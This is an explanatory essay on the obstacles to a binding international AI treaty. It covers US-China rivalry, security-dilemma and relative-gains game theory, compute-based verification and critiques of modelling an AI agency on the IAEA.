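# Why a binding international AI treaty is hard to reach: great-power rivalry and the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency

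## What a binding AI treaty would have to do

A binding international AI treaty would commit states under international law to limits on how they build or use advanced artificial intelligence. No treaty in force caps the power of the AI systems that a state or its companies may build. The best-known proposals would also create an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. By early December 2026, the United States and China had a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, but no binding limits.

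At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are among those urging a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

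### Where the "IAEA for AI" came from

OpenAI proposed an international AI authority before any government took up the idea. Quartz dates the proposal to 22 May 2023, a week after Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had asked the US Congress for a new agency to license large AI models. In the blog post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went further and wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Under the plan, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power, would come under the authority. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system. Companies would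 adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow.

Altman and his two fellow founders proposed something like licensing and inspection, not a ban. They thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Some campaigners now want a prohibition, which goes well beyond the founders' proposal.

Three weeks later, on 12 June 2023, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", as Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reported. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) fairly described this as support for a proposal from AI executives. Altman returned to the idea at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, saying that the world "urgently" needed to regulate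 AI and that a body similar to the IAEA could coordinate the work, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that he also warned in the speech against a dangerous centralisation of AI, a concern slightly at odds with having a single world regulator.

### Compute, dual use and superintelligence

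These proposals all refer to compute, training runs and floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, describes compute as essential for developing, training and deploying AI systems. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, and its size is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in FLOP. Compute appeals to treaty drafters because it comes from physical chips that sit in buildings and draw a great deal of electricity, whereas a model's abilities are much harder to measure.

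Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. AI is more thoroughly dual-use because a developer may not need to change anything. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair also finds them for an attacker. A treaty therefore cannot simply ban AI, as states have done with some weapons, unless its parties are willing to give up the civilian benefits too. It has to set limits based on a system's scale, abilities or use.

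Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported roughly this sense from the industry. But on 29 September 2026 the president issued an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of artificial intelligence. Giella notes that the order's definition points to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, so it includes an ordinary spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI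 ‘super intelligence’*.

An American official who talks about cooperation on "super intelligence" may mean AI in general, while a campaigner who wants to prohibit superintelligence means only systems that surpass people. The two could appear to agree while talking about different things.

### What makes an agreement binding

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A pact among companies is therefore not a treaty, even if formally signed. An "accord" or a "protocol" between states can be a treaty if the states meant to create legal obligations.

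After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it, meaning that it formally declares its consent to be bound. In the United States the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so a minority of the Senate can block any AI treaty. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. A treaty enters into force on the terms set out in its text, commonly after a certain number of ratifications. Until then, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* obliges a state that has signed not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. An AI treaty's entry-into-force clause would need some care, because if any 40 ratifications were enough, the treaty could become law without covering a single leading developer.

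States can also leave a binding treaty, either as its terms provide or with the consent of all the other parties. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state that left an AI treaty would keep its chips, its engineers and any models it had already trained, so the length of the notice period would determine how much warning the other parties got.

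Most of what governments and companies have produced on AI falls short of this standard:

- In a **declaration**, governments state shared aims without legal obligation. The United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the February 2026 summit, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) read this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance of AI.
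- In a **voluntary commitment**, companies or states promise to do something and may stop when they like. Technology executives signed one at the time of Trump's September order, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported. The Brussels Times described its main subject as self-regulation.
- A **dialogue** commits its participants only to talk. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought governments, companies, academics and civil society to Geneva for two days in July 2026, under the programme in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

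These all have some value. A dialogue can lead to a treaty, and governments sometimes keep a declaration more faithfully than a law. But a state that breaks such a commitment violates no legal obligation, and its rivals know this when they decide how far to rely on the commitment.

### The four parts of an arms-limiting treaty

A binding treaty can limit arms only if it defines what it limits, includes the parties that matter, provides for verification (the means by which each party checks that the others comply) and sets out a response to violations. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was fairly specific about what to limit and about inspection, but its central passage had much less on which states must join or what would happen to a state that refused an inspector.

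For AI, everything else depends on the choice of thing to limit. There are four main candidates.

| Thing to limit | What a rule might look like | Parties it needs most | What inspectors would check | Possible response to a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | No run above an agreed number of operations without prior review | States with very large data centres | Chip activity and power use at large sites | Stop the run; release the other parties from the cap |
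| Chips | A ceiling on advanced AI chips, or a register of them | The main buyers, and the places that make the chips | Factory output, sales and location | Cut off further supply |
| Released models | No release until the model passes agreed safety tests | Every state with a capable developer | The finished model and its test results | Withdraw the service, if the developer still controls it |
| Military uses | No AI control over nuclear launch, or over some autonomous weapons | The leading military powers | Weapons and command systems, which states guard closely | Suspend the same restraint on the other side |

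Some arithmetic shows how training runs and chips connect. Analysts often count compute in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. One H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, and a real training run might get 40% of that. Suppose that a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 operations. A run of exactly that size would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

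or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. That is a large and power-hungry installation, and hard to hide in an office building. It is also tiny beside the world total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put global AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s and found that it had grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. The forbidden run would take up less than 0.2% of that stock. So inspectors who had accounted for 99% of the world's chips could still miss a violation several times over, and a cap on training runs would in practice need a good register of chips as well.

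Rules on released models have a different weakness. A developer can shut down a model that it offers as an online service, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, anyone can copy them and no response to a violation will bring them back. Models therefore have to be checked before release. Rules on military uses can be narrow and easy to state, and Guterres called for action against weapons that make autonomous decisions in his Barbados speech. But these rules would require armies to show outsiders the software they least want to show, and that software could be changed the day after it passes an inspection.

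Of the things a binding AI treaty would have to do, responding to violations has the least obvious solution. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves for breaking an AI treaty. That would leave states to respond on their own, through sanctions, cuts in chip supplies, or a rival's return to unrestricted development. The threat of that return is probably the strongest deterrent between equals, but it works only if the rival learns of the breach in time to catch up.

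### Why the United States and China decide the matter

Very few of the almost two hundred states that could sign an AI treaty could break it in a way that mattered. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else in AI development. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg divided the estimated training compute of leading models by country, using data up to August 2026, and found that these two countries accounted for nearly all of it. His chart covers only the models in one selected database, so it would miss small or secret projects elsewhere, but it is still good evidence about who trains the largest models.

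The United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. The two estimates are compatible because the first counts where chips went, while the second counts who owns them and leaves out smuggled chips.

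Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats its own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. The United States leads on all of these numbers, but the size of its lead is uncertain. A treaty would have to reduce that uncertainty, since nobody can cap a stock of chips without first agreeing on how many there are.

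China's domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The gap makes limits hard to negotiate, because a freeze at present levels would lock in the American advantage, which Beijing would resist, while an equal ceiling would require Washington to give that advantage up.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the US government could bring most of it under a treaty by regulating only those firms. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI found that one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres. A limit on chips would therefore need Taiwan's cooperation, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would object to it joining any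 treaty as a state.

### Four positions

People who study the question hold four broad positions on whether such a treaty is possible. One camp holds that great-power rivalry rules out binding limits, because neither the United States nor China will accept restrictions on a technology on which it thinks its power depends. Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that the IAEA is the wrong model, since AI is mostly software and spreads in ways that uranium does not. Advocates of a treaty reply that uncontrolled AI endangers both powers, which gives each a reason to accept limits if it can check that the other is complying. A more cautious group would aim for narrower arrangements, such as channels for communicating about incidents, common safety tests or a rule on a single military use, and put off a general treaty, perhaps indefinitely.

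## The view that rivalry between great powers rules out binding limits

People who hold this view expect the United States and China to refuse any treaty that caps their AI, however good its inspectors are, because AI adds to nearly everything that makes a state powerful. The claim about AI comes mostly from American officials and from analysts of the US-China contest. Political scientists developed the rest of the argument earlier to explain why states that would prefer peace still build fleets and missiles.

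### A limit on AI as a limit on national power

Under most arms treaties, a state gives up one kind of strength. A country that scraps a class of missile keeps its economy, its spies and its other weapons. A cap on the largest AI training runs would affect all of these, if AI proves as useful as governments expect. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, forecasts new materials, new drugs and an "industrial revolution". It describes AI as particularly well suited to processing raw intelligence data, and expects AI to become more useful for both attack and defence in cyberspace. It also credits advanced computing power with enabling "novel military capabilities".

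Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the plan's introduction with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. They wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. When the White House released the plan, Sacks said the country had to "win the AI race" to stay ahead economically and militarily, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

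Dominance is an awkward goal to bring to a negotiation because only one state can be dominant, whereas two can both be rich and fairly safe. An official who takes the word literally has ruled out any treaty that leaves the two sides equal before inspections are even discussed.

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, gave probably the best-known account of how Washington and Beijing see the contest over AI. Bremmer founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind. They called AI "an entirely new means of projecting power" and argued that both governments worry more about the other side getting ahead than about any theoretical danger from the technology itself. Both governments therefore speed up, and both would regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament". In an essay for the IMF that December, they added that each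 government believes it must achieve AI supremacy and that this supremacy must be "denied to the other".

Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing see a zero-sum game "rightly or wrongly", but they do not share that outlook, and they proposed an international arrangement to prevent an all-out arms race. They also describe Beijing's view from outside, and Chinese public statements are less clear-cut. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry complained that "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and a former Chinese ambassador to Washington called for more dialogue, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A sceptic would answer that China has every reason to recommend restraint because it has fewer chips. The evidence that Washington holds the competitive view is much stronger, because American officials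 have put it in writing.

### From anarchy to a race

International-relations scholars use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that because no institution can make and enforce international law, a policy that would benefit every state if all followed it may be disastrous for a state that follows it alone.

Jervis illustrated the point with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who all hold their positions will trap the stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so they have no real conflict of interest, yet each will leave if he suspects that another is about to. Voicing the suspicion gives the others a reason to leave first. Two governments that sincerely wanted an AI treaty would still face this problem, and the UN Security Council, where each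 has a veto, could not solve it for them.

States also cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and those intentions may change. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to the same path. An AI treaty would have to survive changes of government in Washington and a succession in Beijing.

Uncertainty about intentions leads to what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In his main example, Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer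 to Berlin. Grey overlooked what the Germans knew well, that the British navy could cut off their trade and colonies. AI creates the same dilemma in a strong form. If an American agency trains a model to find holes in its own networks, the model can also find holes in Chinese ones, and Chinese planners cannot tell from the outside which use the agency intends.

The strength of this fear depends on how much advantage a lead would bring. ABC News reported that Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins", and Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that both powers expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage for decades. Jervis described a similar dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead for a while. Advocates replied that if the Russians got the bomb first,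 "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

For AI, this dispute depends on whether a state that falls behind can catch up. If it can, the United States, with several times China's computing power, could tolerate some cheating and respond after discovering it. But if the leader can extend its lead by using its AI to build better AI, a few months of undetected cheating might decide the contest. In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman thought developers would probably succeed in building systems that could improve themselves. The case against a treaty therefore depends heavily on the forecast that AI will let the leader pull away.

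Last, a state that holds back alone risks being exploited, and Jervis thought that fear of this drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. Unless a state can survive being cheated, it cannot wait to see what its rival does and must act at the first ambiguous sign. At the extreme, a state that misplaces its trust loses its sovereignty, and Jervis added that sharp differences in values and ideology make that loss worse. All of this makes restraint look worse to an American official thinking about China, or to a Chinese official thinking about the United States.

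Reasoning of this kind can overlook the possibility that both powers hold back. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memorandum about railways that Britain and Russia might build near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up where it started. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build. It did not consider the possibility that neither side would, an omission that Jervis said strongly biased the analysis. The introduction to the AI Action Plan similarly describes the opportunity as "ours to seize, or to lose", without mentioning the case in which both powers hold back.

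### A worked illustration

An example with invented payoffs shows what the argument does and does not establish. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. In each cell below, the American payoff comes first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

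If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 either way, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

This prisoner's dilemma is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The two sides' payoffs total 4 when both race and 6 when both hold back, so a treaty that both kept would leave each better off by 1 than if both raced. People who call the AI race zero-sum often seem to mean only that it is intense, or that neither side trusts the other. Both can be true of a prisoner's dilemma, which still leaves room for a treaty.

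Realists, the scholars who hold that states must put their own survival first, object that these payoffs leave out how much each state gains relative to the others. Kenneth Waltz argued that an insecure state must ask "Who will gain more?", because its partner may later use the larger gain to damage or destroy it. Grieco (1988) built on this passage in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, describing states as "defensive positionalists" that all fear another state will get a lead, even if they don't all want one themselves. According to an Open University course on this problem of relative gains, a state may also turn down gains in one area, such as trade, because it worries about its position in another, such as security. The same AI model can contribute to both.

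To put this into the example, let each state subtract from its own payoff *r* times the payoff of its rival. At *r* = 0 a state cares only about what it gets. At *r* = 1 it minds a gain for its rival as much as it values an equal gain for itself. When both states restrain themselves, each now gets 3 − 3*r*, and when both race, each gets 2 − 2*r*. The gain from a treaty is the difference:

(3 − 3*r*) − (2 − 2*r*) = 1 − *r*.

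A state that races alone gets 4 − *r*, so the extra payoff from cheating on a treaty is (4 − *r*) − (3 − 3*r*) = 1 + 2*r*.

| *r* | Both restrain | Both race | Race alone | Restrain alone | Gain from treaty | Gain from cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

At *r* = 1, the two states gain nothing from a treaty. Their payoffs add up to zero in every case, so the contest is zero-sum and they have nothing to negotiate about. Below that value, a treaty still benefits both states but becomes fragile. At *r* = 0.5, a state gains four times as much by cheating as it gained from the treaty.

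Such a treaty can last if the states face the same choice repeatedly. Jervis noted that racing is the only rational choice if the states play the prisoner's dilemma once, but that this no longer follows if they play it indefinitely. Suppose the states play once a year, each keeps the treaty as long as the other does and races forever after a breach, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's. A state that cheats gains 1 + 2*r* once and loses 1 − *r* in every later year, so keeping the treaty is rational only if *d* is at least (1 + 2*r*)/(2 + *r*). That threshold is 0.5 when *r* is 0, 0.8 when *r* is 0.5, and 1 when *r* is 1. So the more the states care about their relative position, the more they must value the future. Fear of a decisive lead also makes the treaty harder to sustain, since a state that expects one breach to settle the contest will not count on being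 able to punish the breach in later years.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that under Grieco's own formula for relative gains, a state may join an arrangement that benefits its partner more. Grieco had concluded that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it believes that its partners are gaining more, even when it would itself make large gains. In the formula, a state's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own, where *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Lieshout took a state that expects 25 units while its partner gets 60. If *k* is 0.7, the state's satisfaction is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so it joins.

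Grieco's formula is the one in the illustration in different units, with *r* equal to *k*/(1 + *k*). However large *k* becomes, *r* stays below 1, so even a very anxious state in Grieco's model would accept a treaty that gave both sides equal gains, though it would refuse one that favored its rival too heavily. At *r* = 0.5, for instance, a state turns down any deal that gives its rival more than twice what it gets.

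This matters for AI because the obvious treaties favour one side or the other, with a freeze favouring the United States and an equal ceiling favouring China. Both governments could prefer some treaty to none and still fail to agree on which one.

Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens if states reach no agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does. The same would presumably hold for two states that thought uncontrolled AI might destroy them both.

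The effect of rivalry also depends on the number of competitors. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters less when there are more than two. With more states, one that refuses a profitable deal with a rival loses ground to all the others. The frontier of AI has close to two competitors, so the argument that rivalry makes a treaty impossible is at its strongest there.

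### Why American officials reject global rules

Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected outright any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted that the statement differed in tone from earlier American positions. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States argued more broadly that week that the UN is the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. Axios (2025) concluded that if AI causes disasters, the United States may stand outside any global agreement on how to deal with them.

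The AI Action Plan, published two months before the speech, gives the reasons at more length. It says too many of the AI proposals from the UN, the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and other bodies have called for burdensome regulation or for vague codes of conduct that promote alien cultural agendas. The plan also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

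According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration instead wants to set standards in practice by spreading American chips, models and software around the world. The plan recommends that Washington coordinate technology controls with groups of allies and avoid relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies. If the approach works, other countries will follow American rules because they use American products, without Washington accepting any limits in return.

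Kratsios repeated the rejection in February 2026. He said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people and therefore "must be local", and that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". In September 2026 Trump resisted calls for stronger AI regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States, ABC News reported.

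Only some of this is an argument about rivalry. The complaints about bureaucracy and alien values would still apply if China had no AI industry, and the same administration objects to heavy regulation at home on similar grounds. The American refusal is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears, because a president with different views on regulation might reverse it. The competitive part of American policy looks more durable, since Joe Biden's administration, which was far more supportive of AI regulation, had already restricted China's access to advanced chips.

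### Sceptics of arms control in general

Some of the strongest statements of this view are about nuclear weapons. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants to preserve the present world order while China and Russia want to replace it, so they share no idea of stability on which to base a treaty. Trachtenberg, a former deputy under secretary of defense for policy, repeats the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. For example, the United States could easily sign an arms treaty with Britain or France but doesn't need one.

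Trachtenberg's main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. American officials expected that if neither side could shield its population, the Soviet Union would have less reason to build a large offensive force. Instead, he writes, the greatest build-up of Soviet weapons designed to destroy American forces came after the treaty. He concludes that the United States should keep talking to its adversaries but not turn the talks into negotiations.

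The example is weaker than Trachtenberg makes it. A build-up that follows a treaty does not show that the treaty failed, since the build-up might have been larger without it. His thesis also does not easily explain why adversaries sign arms treaties at all. He answers that the Soviet Union signed to slow American technology in areas where it was behind, and that it cheated. But he thereby concedes that rivals can each have a reason to sign, even if their reasons differ. China, which is behind in computing power, might want limits on AI for the same reason the Soviet Union wanted limits on arms. American officials who accept Trachtenberg's history would be suspicious of a Chinese offer for that reason.

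Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, gives a less fatalistic explanation. Leaders weigh the benefits of an agreement against the concessions it would require, and at present they do not feel that the lack of an agreement does them much harm. Weisiger writes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to make the danger of nuclear war clear. Nothing comparable has happened since between today's great powers.

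Weisiger also describes a bargaining problem. A government that seems eager for an arms agreement invites its rival to demand concessions in some other dispute. The more American officials stress the importance of a crisis hotline with Beijing, for example, the more effectively Beijing can show resolve by not answering it. And if an American president did reach an agreement, Weisiger expects that a significant faction in Congress would oppose it as not worth the concessions. Because treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, that faction would not have to be large to block one. Weisiger was writing about nuclear arms, but his reasoning does not depend on the type of weapon.

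### What the view predicts

If states care about their relative position and fear being the only one to hold back, their behaviour should follow a pattern.

| Prediction | Reason | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue without limits | Talking costs neither side any capability | Both powers ratify a cap on training runs, chips or released models |
| Export controls | A state that minds its rival's gains will pay something to reduce them | Washington trades its chip controls for verified Chinese restraint |
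| Exemptions for defence | Military and intelligence uses matter most to relative power | Either power accepts outside checks on its military AI |

The prediction of dialogue but no binding limits is a weaker test than the others, because almost everyone expects that outcome in the short run, including people who want a treaty eventually and people who would be content with something narrower. Before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that the two leaders needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. A meeting that produced such an acknowledgement would be consistent with both her view and Trachtenberg's.

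Export controls are a little more informative, since a government that cared only about its own absolute gains would have less reason to give up sales to slow a rival. But they also fit an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which a government fears what its rival might do with the chips. The most telling evidence would be a government giving up an AI capability that it wants and could have built, because its rival has agreed to do the same. An agreement to ban something that neither side planned to do would prove very little.

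Trachtenberg and Weisiger would also expect governments to respond differently to a serious AI accident. Trachtenberg believes the rivals' goals are irreconcilable, so a disaster should not change their refusal to accept binding limits, and each might race harder to avoid depending on the other's good conduct. On Weisiger's account, a bad enough crisis could make both governments willing to bargain, though he doubts that the Cold War's near-misses did much to change minds.

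## The view that the IAEA is the wrong model for AI

A critic of an "IAEA for AI" can still think a treaty is possible despite great-power rivalry. Several critics want international rules for AI and object only to using nuclear inspection as the template. Their objections concern what the IAEA inspects, whom it inspects and what it can do when a state refuses.

### An agency that promotes what it polices

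President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It began work in 1957, during what Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls a tense phase of the Cold War. Article II of its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose. Countries wanted reactors, training and medical isotopes, and accepted inspection partly to get them.

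The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) gives the fullest recent defence of the model in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both share the technology's benefits and check on its developers. He notes that 178 states, or 92% of the UN's members, belonged to the IAEA when he wrote.

Most of the agency's inspection work comes from a later agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed parties promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Parties may export nuclear material, and the equipment for processing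 it, to states without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect the material.

The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The treaty does not require them to accept inspections, although all five have volunteered some civilian sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

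### What the inspectors count

The IAEA calls its system of checks "safeguards". In a state without nuclear weapons they work roughly as follows:

1. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the design of each facility.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of the material that enters and leaves, and inspectors compare the books with what they find on site.
3. Between visits, cameras record what happens in sensitive areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors can then rely on their last count, which the agency calls "continuity of knowledge".
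4. Inspectors return to count, weigh and sample the material. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because particles of uranium can reveal work that the state did not declare.
5. If the state has accepted an Additional Protocol, it must also report on related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can then visit places that hold no declared material, often at a day's notice. The agency drew up the model for these protocols in 1997, after it had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.
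6. If the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

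Iran provides a real example. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts the country's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kg. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235, and 265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

This agrees with a warning from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should verify such material every month.

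The accounts have to be very good. Each time inspectors close the books, they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Because of measurement error, a plant's accounts of its nuclear material rarely balance exactly. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so someone could remove enough for several bombs without the loss standing out from the error. The agency therefore uses cameras and seals as well as accounting.

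An AI agency would need a similar unit. One candidate is a training run of 10^26 operations, which Belfield treats as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Such a run would occupy about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in fifty years as it is now, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability, so the unit would have to shrink over time. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites.

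### What researchers take from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and most analyses of that idea stress its limits. The common criticisms are that the agency has had trouble with enforcement, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI moves faster than institutions do, that much AI development happens outside governments, and that no event like Hiroshima has united opinion about the danger. Many of the works argue against copying any single institution, and some recommend combining parts of several, such as the IAEA, the UN's climate science panel and the civil aviation agency.

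Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even if the two differ a great deal. The comparison provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a contest between powers, and cautionary examples of what has failed before. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered placing all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

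That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it also supports much of the critics' practical point, because if the lesson of the IAEA is that AI needs a different institution, the IAEA is the wrong template. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so her sample probably leans towards authors who find the comparison useful, which gives their doubts about an "IAEA for AI" more weight.

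### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

Nuclear weapons require special materials that are hard to make. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that these materials also leave distinctive traces, which routine inspections can detect in tiny amounts. They consider AI close to the opposite because it is essentially software, has uses in every part of society, and would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially as developers release more models for anyone to download.

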